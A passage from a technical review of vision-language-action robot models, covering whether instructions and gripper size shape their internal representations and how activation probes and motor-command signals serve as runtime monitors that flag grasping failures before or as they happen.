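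*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) kept the LIBERO-Object scenes but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13% of attempts and for the original one in 86.5%. GR00T N1.7 and two policies that learn to predict future images went for the original object in at least 96% of attempts. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object in 81% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94%.

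Linear probes nonetheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes read the activations of the instruction tokens, which include the object's name, so they may have done little more than recover an input. The result shows that the network doesn't lose the name early on, but not that it connected the name with the right object in the image. In one example, when the researchers changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", π0.5's attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked that up.

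Jiang and colleagues also found that before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for the same object name in the instruction were similar across scenes. After fine-tuning, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This is consistent with the model having learned to rely more on the scene than on the instruction when choosing what to do, though the researchers don't claim that this change causes the failures.

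They estimate that instruction tokens supplied about 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action expert in LIBERO, 10% on the real arm and under 2% on the RoboTwin benchmark. Instructions could still matter when their share is small. Most of the computation for a reach concerns where things are, but a single word could decide which of two objects the arm goes to.

The second October study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), measured the influence of particular words inside the action expert. Wulff and Cangelosi altered instructions from long LIBERO tasks, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement. π0.5 seemed to react more to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect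 as using a synonym for the correct one. If the model were checking whether the requested action was possible, naming an absent object should have made far more difference than using a synonym.

The finding about π0.5 is shaky. To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi mostly estimated the effects from gradients and ran the exact test on only a subset of layers. The estimates correlated with the exact results at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. When a direction was reversed, such as from "left" to "right", the two methods gave effects of opposite sign in π0.5. The study also used recorded demonstrations rather than rollouts, and compared every prediction with the original movement. It can therefore detect whether a word influenced the prediction, but not whether the robot would have followed the new instruction.

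### An edit that restores the goal

Grant and colleagues have much better evidence that π0.5 uses what it encodes about the instruction. When they replaced the instruction in LIBERO-Goal with an equally long string of meaningless function words, the robot completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts. They then added a single direction to the activations at the instruction tokens in layer 2 of the backbone. This direction was the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the function words. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 with the real instruction.

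A random direction of the same size gave only 6 successes, and the direction for a different task gave 2. The edit's direction therefore mattered, and the image alone couldn't have identified the goal. The edits worked in layers 2 and 5, but an earlier trial showed no effect in layers 9 and 13, which suggests that the network processes the instruction in its early layers.

The method didn't carry over unchanged to other models. In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked, but restoring the activations separately at each instruction token succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. GR00T N1.5 did as well with such an edit as with the real instruction. The edit barely helped OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 6 for the filler words alone.

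These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. The edit supplied a goal when no instruction competed with it, in a layout where the policy had always needed to be told the goal. Jiang and colleagues changed the goal in scenes where training had made the instruction unnecessary. A policy seems to use information when its demonstrations required it, but may not use the same kind of information when something else predicted the operator's movements equally well.

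The same could happen with affordances. People who record demonstrations rarely reach for objects the gripper can't hold, so whether an object is graspable hardly ever determines what the policy should do next. A backbone might have learned in earlier training that a large smooth ball is hard to grip, and the policy might still reach for the ball when asked. Demonstrations in which the operator chose the handle because a kettle blocked the rim would make such information useful for predicting the operator's actions.

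### What steering proves about representation

When a specific edit works and equally large random edits don't, the edited activations contain something that can guide behaviour. The goal edit in π0.5 meets this standard. The mug experiment falls somewhat short, because Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their controller with changed prompts and value vectors but didn't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size.

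A successful edit doesn't show what the activations represent under normal conditions. The probe for the mug predicted which grasp the robot would make, so it read something like the robot's intended action, meaning what it would do if the policy ran uninterrupted. Editing the activations to push the probe's output from "rim" to "handle" changed the grasp. It didn't make the network treat the rim as harder to grasp, and the network may not estimate that difficulty at all.

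Harding's criteria also require that a representation can be wrong. None of these experiments traced a robot's failure to a mistaken value and then prevented the failure by correcting that value. The closest result is in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering* (Miao and colleagues, 2026). According to Grant and colleagues, pushing one layer's activations towards those typical of successful attempts made π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 succeed more often. But successful attempts differ from failures in many ways, so the result doesn't identify a particular mistake about what the robot could do.

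To steer an affordance, researchers would have to train the probe to predict whether each grasp works when the robot tries it, rather than which grasp the robot chose. They could then edit the policy's activations to lower the predicted success of the rim grasp and let the policy continue. If the robot switched to the handle, the edit might only have made a fixed change to its approach path. Such a change couldn't easily explain the robot's behavior if the same edit led it to take the handle when the handle was free and the sides when a kettle stood in front of the handle.

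## Are action possibilities encoded relative to the robot's body?

Whether a robot can grasp an object depends on its gripper as well as the object. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026) lists everyday examples for two grippers, one that opens to 85 mm and one that opens to 140 mm. Both can close around a soup can 68 mm across, only the larger one can close around a 102 mm can, and neither can hold a 145 mm pitcher. A network could encode everything about the 102 mm can, including its width, and still be wrong about whether one of the grippers can close around it. Varying the robot's body therefore separates affordances from knowledge about objects.

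Warren found that people's judgments of which stairs they could climb depended on the height of the stairs relative to their own leg length. Researchers have looked for something similar in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, and less often in robot models.

### Describing a body in words

A VLA's backbone starts out as a vision-language model, so the VLA could inherit information about what different bodies can do. Researchers usually test for this information by describing a body in the prompt and asking what that body could do with the objects in an image.

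*Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 descriptions of six imaginary mobile robots. Each robot had one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. Some descriptions included limits. For instance, the scooping robot could only take objects lighter than 1 kg and no wider than 30 cm. People labelled what each robot could do with 100 kinds of object. The researchers scored the models' answers against these labels using F1, which is 1 for a perfect set of answers and falls with every missed or wrongly added one.

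Gemini did best on the six robots, with an average of 0.50. On a humanoid robot it scored 0.36, while Claude scored 0.53. The humanoid test counted only pushing, picking and lifting, so a model got no credit for good answers such as throwing a tennis ball. The scores therefore don't show that Gemini handled unusual bodies better than humanlike ones.

The descriptions of the other robots also named the ability being tested, so a model could answer "push" because the prompt mentioned pushing, without reasoning about the body. The limits on these abilities are a better test, and the models often ignored them. The lifting robot had to get underneath an object to lift it, but GPT-5 and Claude often listed things lying on the ground. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models suggested it could cut a screwdriver. Overall, though, the models missed many more possible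 actions than they invented.

Older models, from early 2025 or before, did very badly on a harder test. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) included questions about affordances that differ between individuals, such as a stroller that an infant can sit in and an adult can't. The best of 17 models answered 12% correctly, compared with 76% to 82% for people. The gap probably exaggerates how far the models were behind people, because the researchers had revised questions until a model got them wrong, and an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others.

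### Changing the persona

Another approach is to tell the model who is looking at the scene. Murad Farzulla tested seven such prompts and reported in an early version of the study that the objects and uses a model listed depended heavily on the persona. He has since withdrawn the main interpretation in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026). The model had returned an empty list in 363 of 3,213 answers, 307 of them for the chef persona. The original analysis counted each empty list as sharing no words with the other answers, which made the personas look more different than they were.

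Farzulla then ran a better-controlled experiment with 48 new images and four personas: an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. Each prompt came in two wordings, and the models answered each version twice with different random seeds. The table shows the average distance between answers about the same image, where 0 means that a text-comparison model treats them as identical:

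| Model | Different persona | Different wording | Different random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.341 |

Answers about different images were about 0.86 apart, so the measure can detect large differences. Changing the persona changed Qwen's answers barely more than rewording the prompt did. It changed LLaVA's answers less than asking the same question again did.

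This is weak evidence against body-relative knowledge, because only the wheelchair user clearly has a different body from the others. The averages include every pair of personas, so they could hide an effect specific to the wheelchair user. The experiment also measured whether the answers changed, not whether they were right. A model could list different uses for a wheelchair user by following a stereotype.

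Prompts can also reveal the answer. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) asked three OpenAI models how to operate parts of objects, such as buttons and doors. When the models were shown where the part was but not told its name, all three scored at or below 53%, the score for always giving the same answer. Naming the part raised their scores to between 68% and 74%, and GPT-5 did just as well without the image. The word "button" is enough to suggest pushing. Similarly, a model that reads "90 mm jar" and "85 mm gripper" only has to compare two numbers, whereas a robot has to work out both from its cameras and joint readings.

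### Acting through a simulated body

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models by having them control a simulated body. Every half second, the model received an image from the body's viewpoint and a text record of recent steps, then chose a skill, such as walking a given distance, turning by a given angle or sitting down at a given height. A separate network generated the movement. The simulator prevented falls but let walls and furniture block the body, so failures usually came from bad decisions rather than poor balance.

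The researchers tested nine models on 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. In each episode, the model had to find an object and walk to it, and about half the episodes also required sitting on the object. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 65% of episodes and reached it in 42%. It sat down in 17% of the episodes that required sitting.

Across all nine models, the body failed to reach 68% of the targets that the models had found. In about a third of these failures, the model kept the body moving after it had arrived or kept walking it into an obstacle. In another 30%, the model stopped the body too far from the target. When the body reached a seat, it failed to sit on it 71% of the time, most often because the model made it sit down where there was nothing to sit on.

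Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness". The models did often fail to track the body's position, but they received no joint positions or contact signals, which many robots provide, and had to infer the position from images and text. The body also had the same proportions in every episode, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would predict that a shorter body needs a lower seat.

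### What transfers between robots

Many robot models are trained on data from several bodies, which should make encoding the differences between bodies more useful. But each robot still needs some work specific to it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) defines the embodiment gap as the gap between what robots can share, such as models and data, and what a particular robot needs to carry out an action. If a robot with a shorter arm replays the path of another robot's gripper, it may not reach the target. Even if it does, a different gripper may touch the object in a different place.

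*LAP* (2026) reports that three open VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct and the base version of π0.5) produced no meaningful movements on any of the unfamiliar robots tested. X-VLA moved smoothly and sometimes approached the object, but never lined up the gripper accurately enough to handle it. *GraspGen-X* (2026) proposes that a model needs an explicit description of an unfamiliar gripper to grasp objects with it.

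These failures don't show that the models lack body-relative information. A policy might correctly encode that the new gripper can hold the jar but still fail because its commands move the new arm differently from the old one.

Successful transfer between robots is just as hard to interpret. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a policy trained on a UR3 arm succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on that arm and 62.2% on a Flexiv arm, which has an extra joint. The policy outputs positions and orientations for the gripper rather than joint angles, so it can control both arms without representing the difference between them.

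*Cloak* (2026) is an even clearer example, because the method hides the gripper from the VLA. The researchers trained a policy on one gripper and then used it with three bodies it had never controlled, including a robotic hand. The policy's average progress through the tasks was 88% with the original gripper and 82% to 86% with the new bodies. With the gripper hidden, the policy can't determine from the images how far the gripper opens. The transfer probably worked because the test objects suited all these bodies, so the policy didn't need to distinguish between the bodies.

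Training on many bodies may encourage a network to ignore the differences between them. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that VLAs began to benefit from human videos once their pretraining covered enough scenes, tasks and robots. Adding the videos nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the videos. The paper attributes the improvement to representations that don't depend on whether a human or a robot is acting. Such representations can't encode that a hand can hold something the gripper can't, though other features in the same network might.

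*WLA³* (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise twelve types of action in human videos and tested it on robot videos, then did the reverse. Average accuracy was 21%, compared with about 8% for guessing if the actions were equally common. This is some evidence of shared information about actions, but the probe only identified actions being performed, not other actions that were possible.

### Why experiments with one gripper can't settle it

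Most of the probing studies described so far used policies fine-tuned for a single arm and gripper. If the gripper's maximum opening is fixed, a probe can't distinguish an object's width from whether it fits in the gripper, however much data the researchers collect. The same problem arises for reachability when the arm's length never changes.

Pooling data from many robots doesn't automatically solve this, because each robot often has its own laboratory, cameras and tasks, so a network can recognise the robot from the background. To separate the effect of the body from that of the surroundings, researchers would have to change only the gripper.

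Yaseen and colleagues did this in simulation, though with a network built for the purpose rather than a VLA. The network receives an object's three-dimensional shape and 21 numbers that describe the robot, including its reach, its joint limits and how far the gripper opens. It marks the parts that the robot can grasp. The training labels came from a simulated robot that tried to grasp each candidate point from five directions. A point counted as graspable if at least one attempt lifted the object.

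Including the description of the robot increased the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by only 1.18 percentage points. This is probably because the two grippers can grasp many of the same things, such as spoons and tool handles, so a network that ignores the gripper is still usually right. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network on one gripper's attempts and tested it on the other gripper. For grasps around the body of an object, the overlap was 63% after training on the larger gripper, but only 27% after training on the smaller one. The smaller gripper couldn't close around most of the objects, so its attempts provided few successful examples.

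Affordance labels based on human hands can also be wrong for a robot. *ART* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2026) used maps of where people would touch objects to guide a real arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with the original maps and 86.5% after a network adapted them to the gripper. A backbone that learned about mugs from pictures of people holding them might need a similar correction.

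These networks show that a model can learn body-relative affordances when researchers give it the right labels. No published study appears to have probed a VLA for graspability or reachability across different bodies, so it is still unknown whether VLAs learn such affordances from demonstrations.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could fill this gap with two grippers, one opening to 60 mm and the other to 85 mm, and objects from 40 to 100 mm wide. They would first have to measure what each gripper can actually hold, because an object that only just fits is hard to grasp. The creators of *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset for diversity and reproducibility* (2020) scaled every object so that its smallest dimension was at most 80% of the gripper's width. Suppose that grasps around the sides turn out to be reliable up to 90% of the opening. The limits are then 54 mm for the small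 gripper and 76.5 mm for the large one:

| Object width | Width ÷ 60 mm | Small gripper can hold it | Width ÷ 85 mm | Large gripper can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 0.67 | yes | 0.47 | yes |
| 50 mm | 0.83 | yes | 0.59 | yes |
| 60 mm | 1.00 | no | 0.71 | yes |
| 70 mm | 1.17 | no | 0.82 | yes |
| 80 mm | 1.33 | no | 0.94 | no |
| 90 mm | 1.50 | no | 1.06 | no |
| 100 mm | 1.67 | no | 1.18 | no |

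The 60 and 70 mm objects matter most, because the correct answer for them depends on the gripper. A test with mostly smaller and larger objects could give a high score to a probe that ignores the gripper, much as the average did for Yaseen and colleagues.

The policy should learn from demonstrations with both grippers in the same scenes, and the cameras should show the fingers. When an object is too wide for the gripper to hold by the sides, the operator should grasp it by the rim. Imitating the operator then requires the policy to account for whether the object fits the gripper. The objects should also vary in shape and distance from the camera, so that the policy can't infer their width from their identity or their size in the image alone.

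Researchers would record activations before the arm moves and simulate the side grasp to see whether it works. They should then train the probe on one gripper and test it on the other. Training it on both would be less informative, because the probe could compute the comparison itself.

For example, suppose that one activation encodes the object's width *w* in centimetres and another encodes the gripper's opening *o*. A probe trained on both grippers could learn

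0.9*o* − *w*

which is positive when the object fits. For a 7 cm object, this gives 0.65 with the large gripper and −1.6 with the small one. Both answers are correct, although the layer contains only two separate measurements.

If the probe is trained only on the large gripper, *o* is always 8.5, and the probe can learn 7.65 − *w* instead. It then gives 0.65 for the small gripper too, which is wrong. But if the layer encodes the ratio *w*/*o*, the probe learns 0.9 − *w*/*o*. For the small gripper this gives 0.9 − 7/6, or about −0.27, which is correct. So if the boundary moves from 76.5 to 54 mm without retraining the probe, the network itself has probably combined the width and the opening.

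Two controls would test for simpler explanations. The first is to fit the large gripper with fingers of a different colour. This shouldn't move the boundary, because the gripper can still hold the same objects. The second is to start with the large gripper half closed, so that its fingers are 60 mm apart. This shouldn't move the boundary either, because the gripper can still open wide enough to take the 70 mm object. If the boundary does move in the second control, the activations follow the visible gap between the fingers rather than what the gripper can do.

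The same design would work for reachability, with arms of two lengths and objects at various distances. The boundary between reachable and unreachable objects should then depend on the ratio of the object's distance to the arm's reach.

### What each result would mean

If the boundary stayed at 76.5 mm for both grippers, the probe would have found the object's size rather than an affordance. An ecological psychologist could say that the network isn't attuned to the relation between the object and the gripper. One could reply, based on Millikan's theory, that the network represents the fit but gets it wrong for the small gripper, but this reply would be weaker here because the policy would have trained with both grippers.

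The boundary might instead be correct only when the probe had been trained on both grippers. An engineer could still use such a probe to predict whether a grasp will work, but it would be evidence only that the model represents the components of an affordance, unless a later layer combined them. If the robot switched to the rim at about 54 mm with the small gripper and 76.5 mm with the large one, something in the system must be taking both the object's size and the gripper's size into account.

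A boundary that moved with the gripper would support both views. Ecological psychologists could treat it as attunement to a ratio, while defenders of representation could say that the network encodes whether the object fits. The representational view would need evidence that the policy uses this information and can get it wrong. To test this, researchers could edit the activations so that the network encoded a 50 mm object as too wide for the small gripper, and see whether the robot took it by the rim instead.

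The robot might also choose the right grasp even though no probe could find a boundary before the robot moved. That result would suit the ecological view best, especially if the boundary became readable only once the fingers and the object appeared together in the wrist camera. The robot would then be discovering, by approaching the object, whether it fits. A defender of representation could reply that the earlier activations encode the fit in a form that a linear probe can't read. Researchers could test this reply by covering the wrist camera during the approach. If the robot still chose correctly, it must have got the information some other way.

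## Do internal signals reveal a coming failure in time?

If a robot's network activations look different when an attempt is going to fail, an engineer may be able to use them to stop the robot before it spills coffee, without finding an affordance in the network. Several groups have built runtime monitors on this idea, which watch a robot during operation and raise an alarm or stop it. These monitors separate failures from successes well above chance, but there is much less evidence that they do so early enough to prevent the failure.

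### From activations to an alarm

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The detector takes the final layer's activations, just before the model turns them into action tokens or a flow-matching step, and condenses them into one vector. A small network with one or two layers then computes a failure score. The researchers tried two versions of this network. One scores each step separately and keeps a running total. The other is an LSTM, which carries memory from step to step and produces a score between 0 and 1.

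The training labels show only whether each attempt succeeded. Training therefore pushes the score up at every step of a failed attempt, including early steps before anything went wrong, and down at every step of a successful one.

The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful attempts to limit false alarms. Suppose an engineer has 19 successful attempts and accepts a false alarm in 10% of future successes. The engineer ranks the highest scores from each attempt. If the top three are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, the threshold is 0.71. The highest score from a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places, which are below all 19 values, between two neighboring values, or above them all. Two of these places are above 0.71, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

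SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time, staying a margin above the average score of successful attempts at each step. This limits false alarms but puts no limit on missed failures. The limit on false alarms depends on new attempts resembling the ones used to set the threshold, so it may not hold on an unfamiliar task.

Gu and colleagues measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, the version of their detector that adds up its scores averaged 0.81 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, it did best with a version of π0 in the SimplerEnv simulator (0.85) and worst with π0 and OpenVLA in LIBERO (both 0.73). Across 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, it also beat the other detectors they tested.

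Transfer to unseen tasks makes sense if failures resemble one another. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* reports that activations during failures share much of their structure across tasks, while those during successes are mostly specific to one task. For example, an arm stuck hovering over a mug may produce much the same activations as one stuck over a can of soup.

But an arm that hovers uselessly is already failing. Gu and colleagues suggest that SAFE may be able to raise the alarm before a failure happens, based on average detection times and failure times that they labelled by hand. In their examples, though, the alarm came after OpenVLA had missed a grasp and carried on to the placing movement, after an object had slipped from the gripper, or after the policy had frozen. An alarm at that point could still prevent further damage, but it would be too late to prevent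 the initial failure.

### Falling behind schedule

SAFE needs failed attempts for training, and collecting them on a real robot is expensive and sometimes unsafe. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this by decoding how much of a task remains. They fitted a linear probe to π0.5's backbone activations from successful attempts, labelling each step with the share of the attempt still to come, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares the probe's output with the share that would remain in an average successful attempt:

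score = predicted share remaining − (1 − *t*/μ)

Here *t* is the number of steps so far and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. Suppose μ is 200 steps and the alarm threshold is 0.25. The arm gets stuck at step 60, with 70% of the task remaining, and the probe's output stays at 0.7. The score reaches the threshold at step 110, 50 steps after the arm got stuck, because 0.7 − (1 − 110/200) = 0.25. Before the first movement, the expected share of the task remaining is 1, so the score can't normally be positive. This monitor detects delays and has almost no way to predict a failure before the robot moves.

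In VLABench, another simulation benchmark, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on whole attempts at six tasks, and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. The table shows how many failures each monitor had detected by a given point in the attempt, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. Robometer is a separate vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video.

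| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every monitor had caught fewer than 40% of failures by halfway through the episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues labelled when each failure occurred but reported detection times as fractions of the episode, so their figures don't show how many alarms came before the failure.

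The progress score depends partly on elapsed time, so if a failed attempt runs until the time limit, its score rises towards the end even when the probe's output hardly changes. The researchers didn't test a monitor that uses only elapsed time. Time can't explain the whole result, though, because the same formula with a probe on Robometer's activations before fine-tuning reached only 0.61, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that experiment. A probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0.5's backbone, reached 0.88, so much of the information about progress is available to a model that never learned to control a robot.

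The probe also worked on a real Franka arm. On tasks left out of training, it distinguished moments before a failure from moments after it with a ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 and 0.51 for the two versions of SAFE. Results for single tasks were erratic, as expected with 20 attempts per task. For pouring coffee beans without spilling them, the score was 0.26 (worse than guessing) when the training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills are partly random and take up so little of the image that the activations may barely change. If so, this kind of monitor may be least reliable for accidents like spills.

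### Unfamiliar states and changing plans

A policy that is about to fail may enter an unfamiliar internal state or keep changing its plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks for both signs without using data from failed attempts.

Their first check measures how far the last activations before the output are from those produced by the fine-tuning data. It scales this distance by how much the fine-tuning activations normally vary. In a flow-matching model, the activations also depend on random noise. The researchers hold this noise fixed so that only changes in the robot's observations can affect the result.

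The second check uses only the motor commands. The unused end of each action chunk covers the same moments as the start of the next one. If the old chunk would have taken the gripper to the mug's rim and the new one takes it to the handle, they disagree. The monitor divides the disagreement by how far the arm is moving, because a centimetre of disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement. It then averages the result over time, since a successful policy may also occasionally change its plan. The combined monitor raises an alarm if either check exceeds its threshold.

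These are the results for π0.5 on five real tasks. The researchers set the thresholds from 20 successful attempts per task and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% on each check.

| Task | Feature shift: failures caught / false alarms | Chunk disagreement: failures caught / false alarms | Either: failures caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3% / 0% | 82% / 14% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer | 61% / 12% | 50% / 25% | 69% / 33% |
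| Kitchen | 1% / 5% | 89% / 7% | 89% / 12% |
| Stack T | 53% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer | 24% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 33% / 0% |

(The paper prints identical figures for π0.5 and X-VLA on a sixth task, so at least one set is probably wrong.)

Neither check is enough by itself. In two tasks, feature shift missed nearly every failure, but checking the commands caught them. The false alarm rate on the drawer task was far above the target, partly because 20 attempts are too few to estimate a 5% rate and partly because either check can trigger the alarm.

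Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 usually ignored its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues tested only familiar tasks under changed conditions. They did not measure the time between alarm and failure, arguing that any single moment of failure is arbitrary because their robots could retry a failed step.

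Another result suggests that a model's indecision about which way to move can indicate failure. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to classify the direction of the arm's movement and the state of the gripper. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal of failure on LIBERO tasks, ahead of measures based on attention and the gripper probe. Probes trained on random labels were less useful, so the signal depends on the probe having learned real directions. But Yang and Mokalla summarised each signal over a whole episode, so their result shows that failed episodes differ from successful ones but doesn't show that a monitor could detect a coming failure in time.

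### Are activations better than motor commands?

Chunk disagreement doesn't require access to the network, so activations are worth reading only if they add information. The table compares internal signals with output-side signals on the same attempts. The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher for monitors that catch many failures with few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

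| Test | Measure | Internal signal | Output-side signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, unseen simulated tasks | ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, unseen simulated tasks, whole attempts | ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, unseen simulated tasks, single moments | ROC-AUC | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, unseen real tasks, single moments | ROC-AUC | 0.81 | 0.59 |
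| Seligmann and colleagues, π0.5, six real tasks | Precision-recall | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Seligmann and colleagues, X-VLA, six real tasks | Precision-recall | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Seligmann and colleagues, π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | Precision-recall | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Seligmann and colleagues, X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | Precision-recall | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The first row covers the three set-ups in which the model outputs action chunks, and compares SAFE's summed scores with a simple measure of chunk disagreement. SAFE had an advantage because it trained on failures, while the output-side signal needed no training. In the next three rows, neither signal used failures, but the output-side signal took extra computation because it measures the variety among several action chunks drawn for the same moment. The last four rows are the fairest test, because both signals take little computation and neither needs failures.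 The motor-command signal did better in all four, though feature shift tended to raise the alarm earlier, especially with X-VLA.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) report a much larger advantage for activations. Covering part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle cut success from 57% to 17%. A linear probe on layer 16 distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. Their output-side signal, how much the actions varied under slight image jitter, scored 0.50.

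The probe's training and test attempts shared the same tasks and starting states, so its score is weaker evidence than it appears. The score fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it. If their software detected no drop, wrong object or stall, they counted the time limit as the moment of failure, so the probe may partly have detected the end of a long attempt. It also raised an average of 3.3 warnings per episode when the images were normal.

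Other comparisons depend just as much on the choice of output signal. *VLAConf* (2026) predicts success from the internal features of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In LIBERO, this separated failures from successes better than using action-token probabilities or running the model repeatedly with different prompts. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) tested simpler signals on three smaller policies. Counting how often the commands reversed direction predicted failure with a ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.93. Checking for excessive speed, which the paper describes as the most common safety mechanism in deployment code, scored 0.41 to 0.69.

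Activations therefore have no general advantage over commands. They seem most useful on unfamiliar tasks, and an engineer who can't access them can still build a reasonable failure alarm from the commands.

### Warnings while there is still time

If a grasp on the mug's handle is going to fail, a monitor could flag it before the arm moves, during the approach, or after the mug has tipped. Accuracy over a whole attempt doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a monitor can score well by recognising a mug that has already tipped over.

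Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, try to prevent this through the training data. They labelled when each failure began, defined as an obvious mistake or a stall that called for intervention, and trained their detector only on steps up to that point. The detector takes its input from the backbones of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They measured its performance as the area under a curve that counts only alarms raised by the time the failure began. On unseen tasks, it improved on the best earlier learned detector by up to 30%.

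They also set the threshold to limit both false alarms and missed or late detections. Both limits held in every run for which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier detectors. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the earlier detectors. Engineers therefore can't assume that a conformal guarantee will hold when the robot gets a new task.

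Labelling the start of each failure takes a lot of work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector from whole-attempt labels without treating every step of a failure as bad. Training pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the steepest rise in each failed attempt and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. On two sets of unseen tasks with a real arm, the detector's accuracy averaged 91% and 97%, weighting failures and successes equally, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. Its alarms came near the start of the failure, which is better than at the end of the episode but may still be too late.

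Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) test most directly whether there is still time to prevent a failure, in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*. They ran OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. To estimate the point of no return for each failure, they restored the simulator to many moments in the attempt and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first tested moment for which no continuation succeeded from that moment or any later one.

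With a low alarm threshold, the monitor flagged 88% of failures before this point, with a median lead of 190 steps in episodes of up to 520. But it raised a false alarm in 64% of successful attempts. At a medium threshold, it flagged 55% of failures in time, with a lead of 160 steps and false alarms in 25% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, it flagged 33%, with a lead of 70 steps and false alarms in 14% of successful attempts.

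OpenVLA failed in about half of these attempts. False alarms would be a bigger problem with a robot that failed less often. If a robot failed in only 5% of 1,000 attempts, the medium threshold would produce about 28 timely alarms and 238 false ones, and people would probably soon start to ignore the monitor.

The monitor may also depend on recognising the task or scene rather than on an internal forecast of failure. OpenVLA's success rate varied from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so knowing the task helps to predict the outcome. Rogers and colleagues didn't compare their monitor with one given only the task. They used activations from the model's first layer, averaged over the image tokens, which probably reflect the visible scene more than anything the policy has computed about its next movements. The point of no return is also approximate, because four continuations are few and the added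 randomness can free a stuck arm or make it drop something.

None of these studies separately tests whether failure can be predicted before the robot starts to move. Rogers and colleagues come closest, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 within the first 80 steps, but each of their predictions uses 40 steps of activity. A proper test would record activations from the first image, while the arm is still, across many layouts of the same task. If the failure score were higher when a kettle blocked the mug than when the mug stood free, the network would contain a signal of likely failure before the attempt began.

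### What a failure score leaves out

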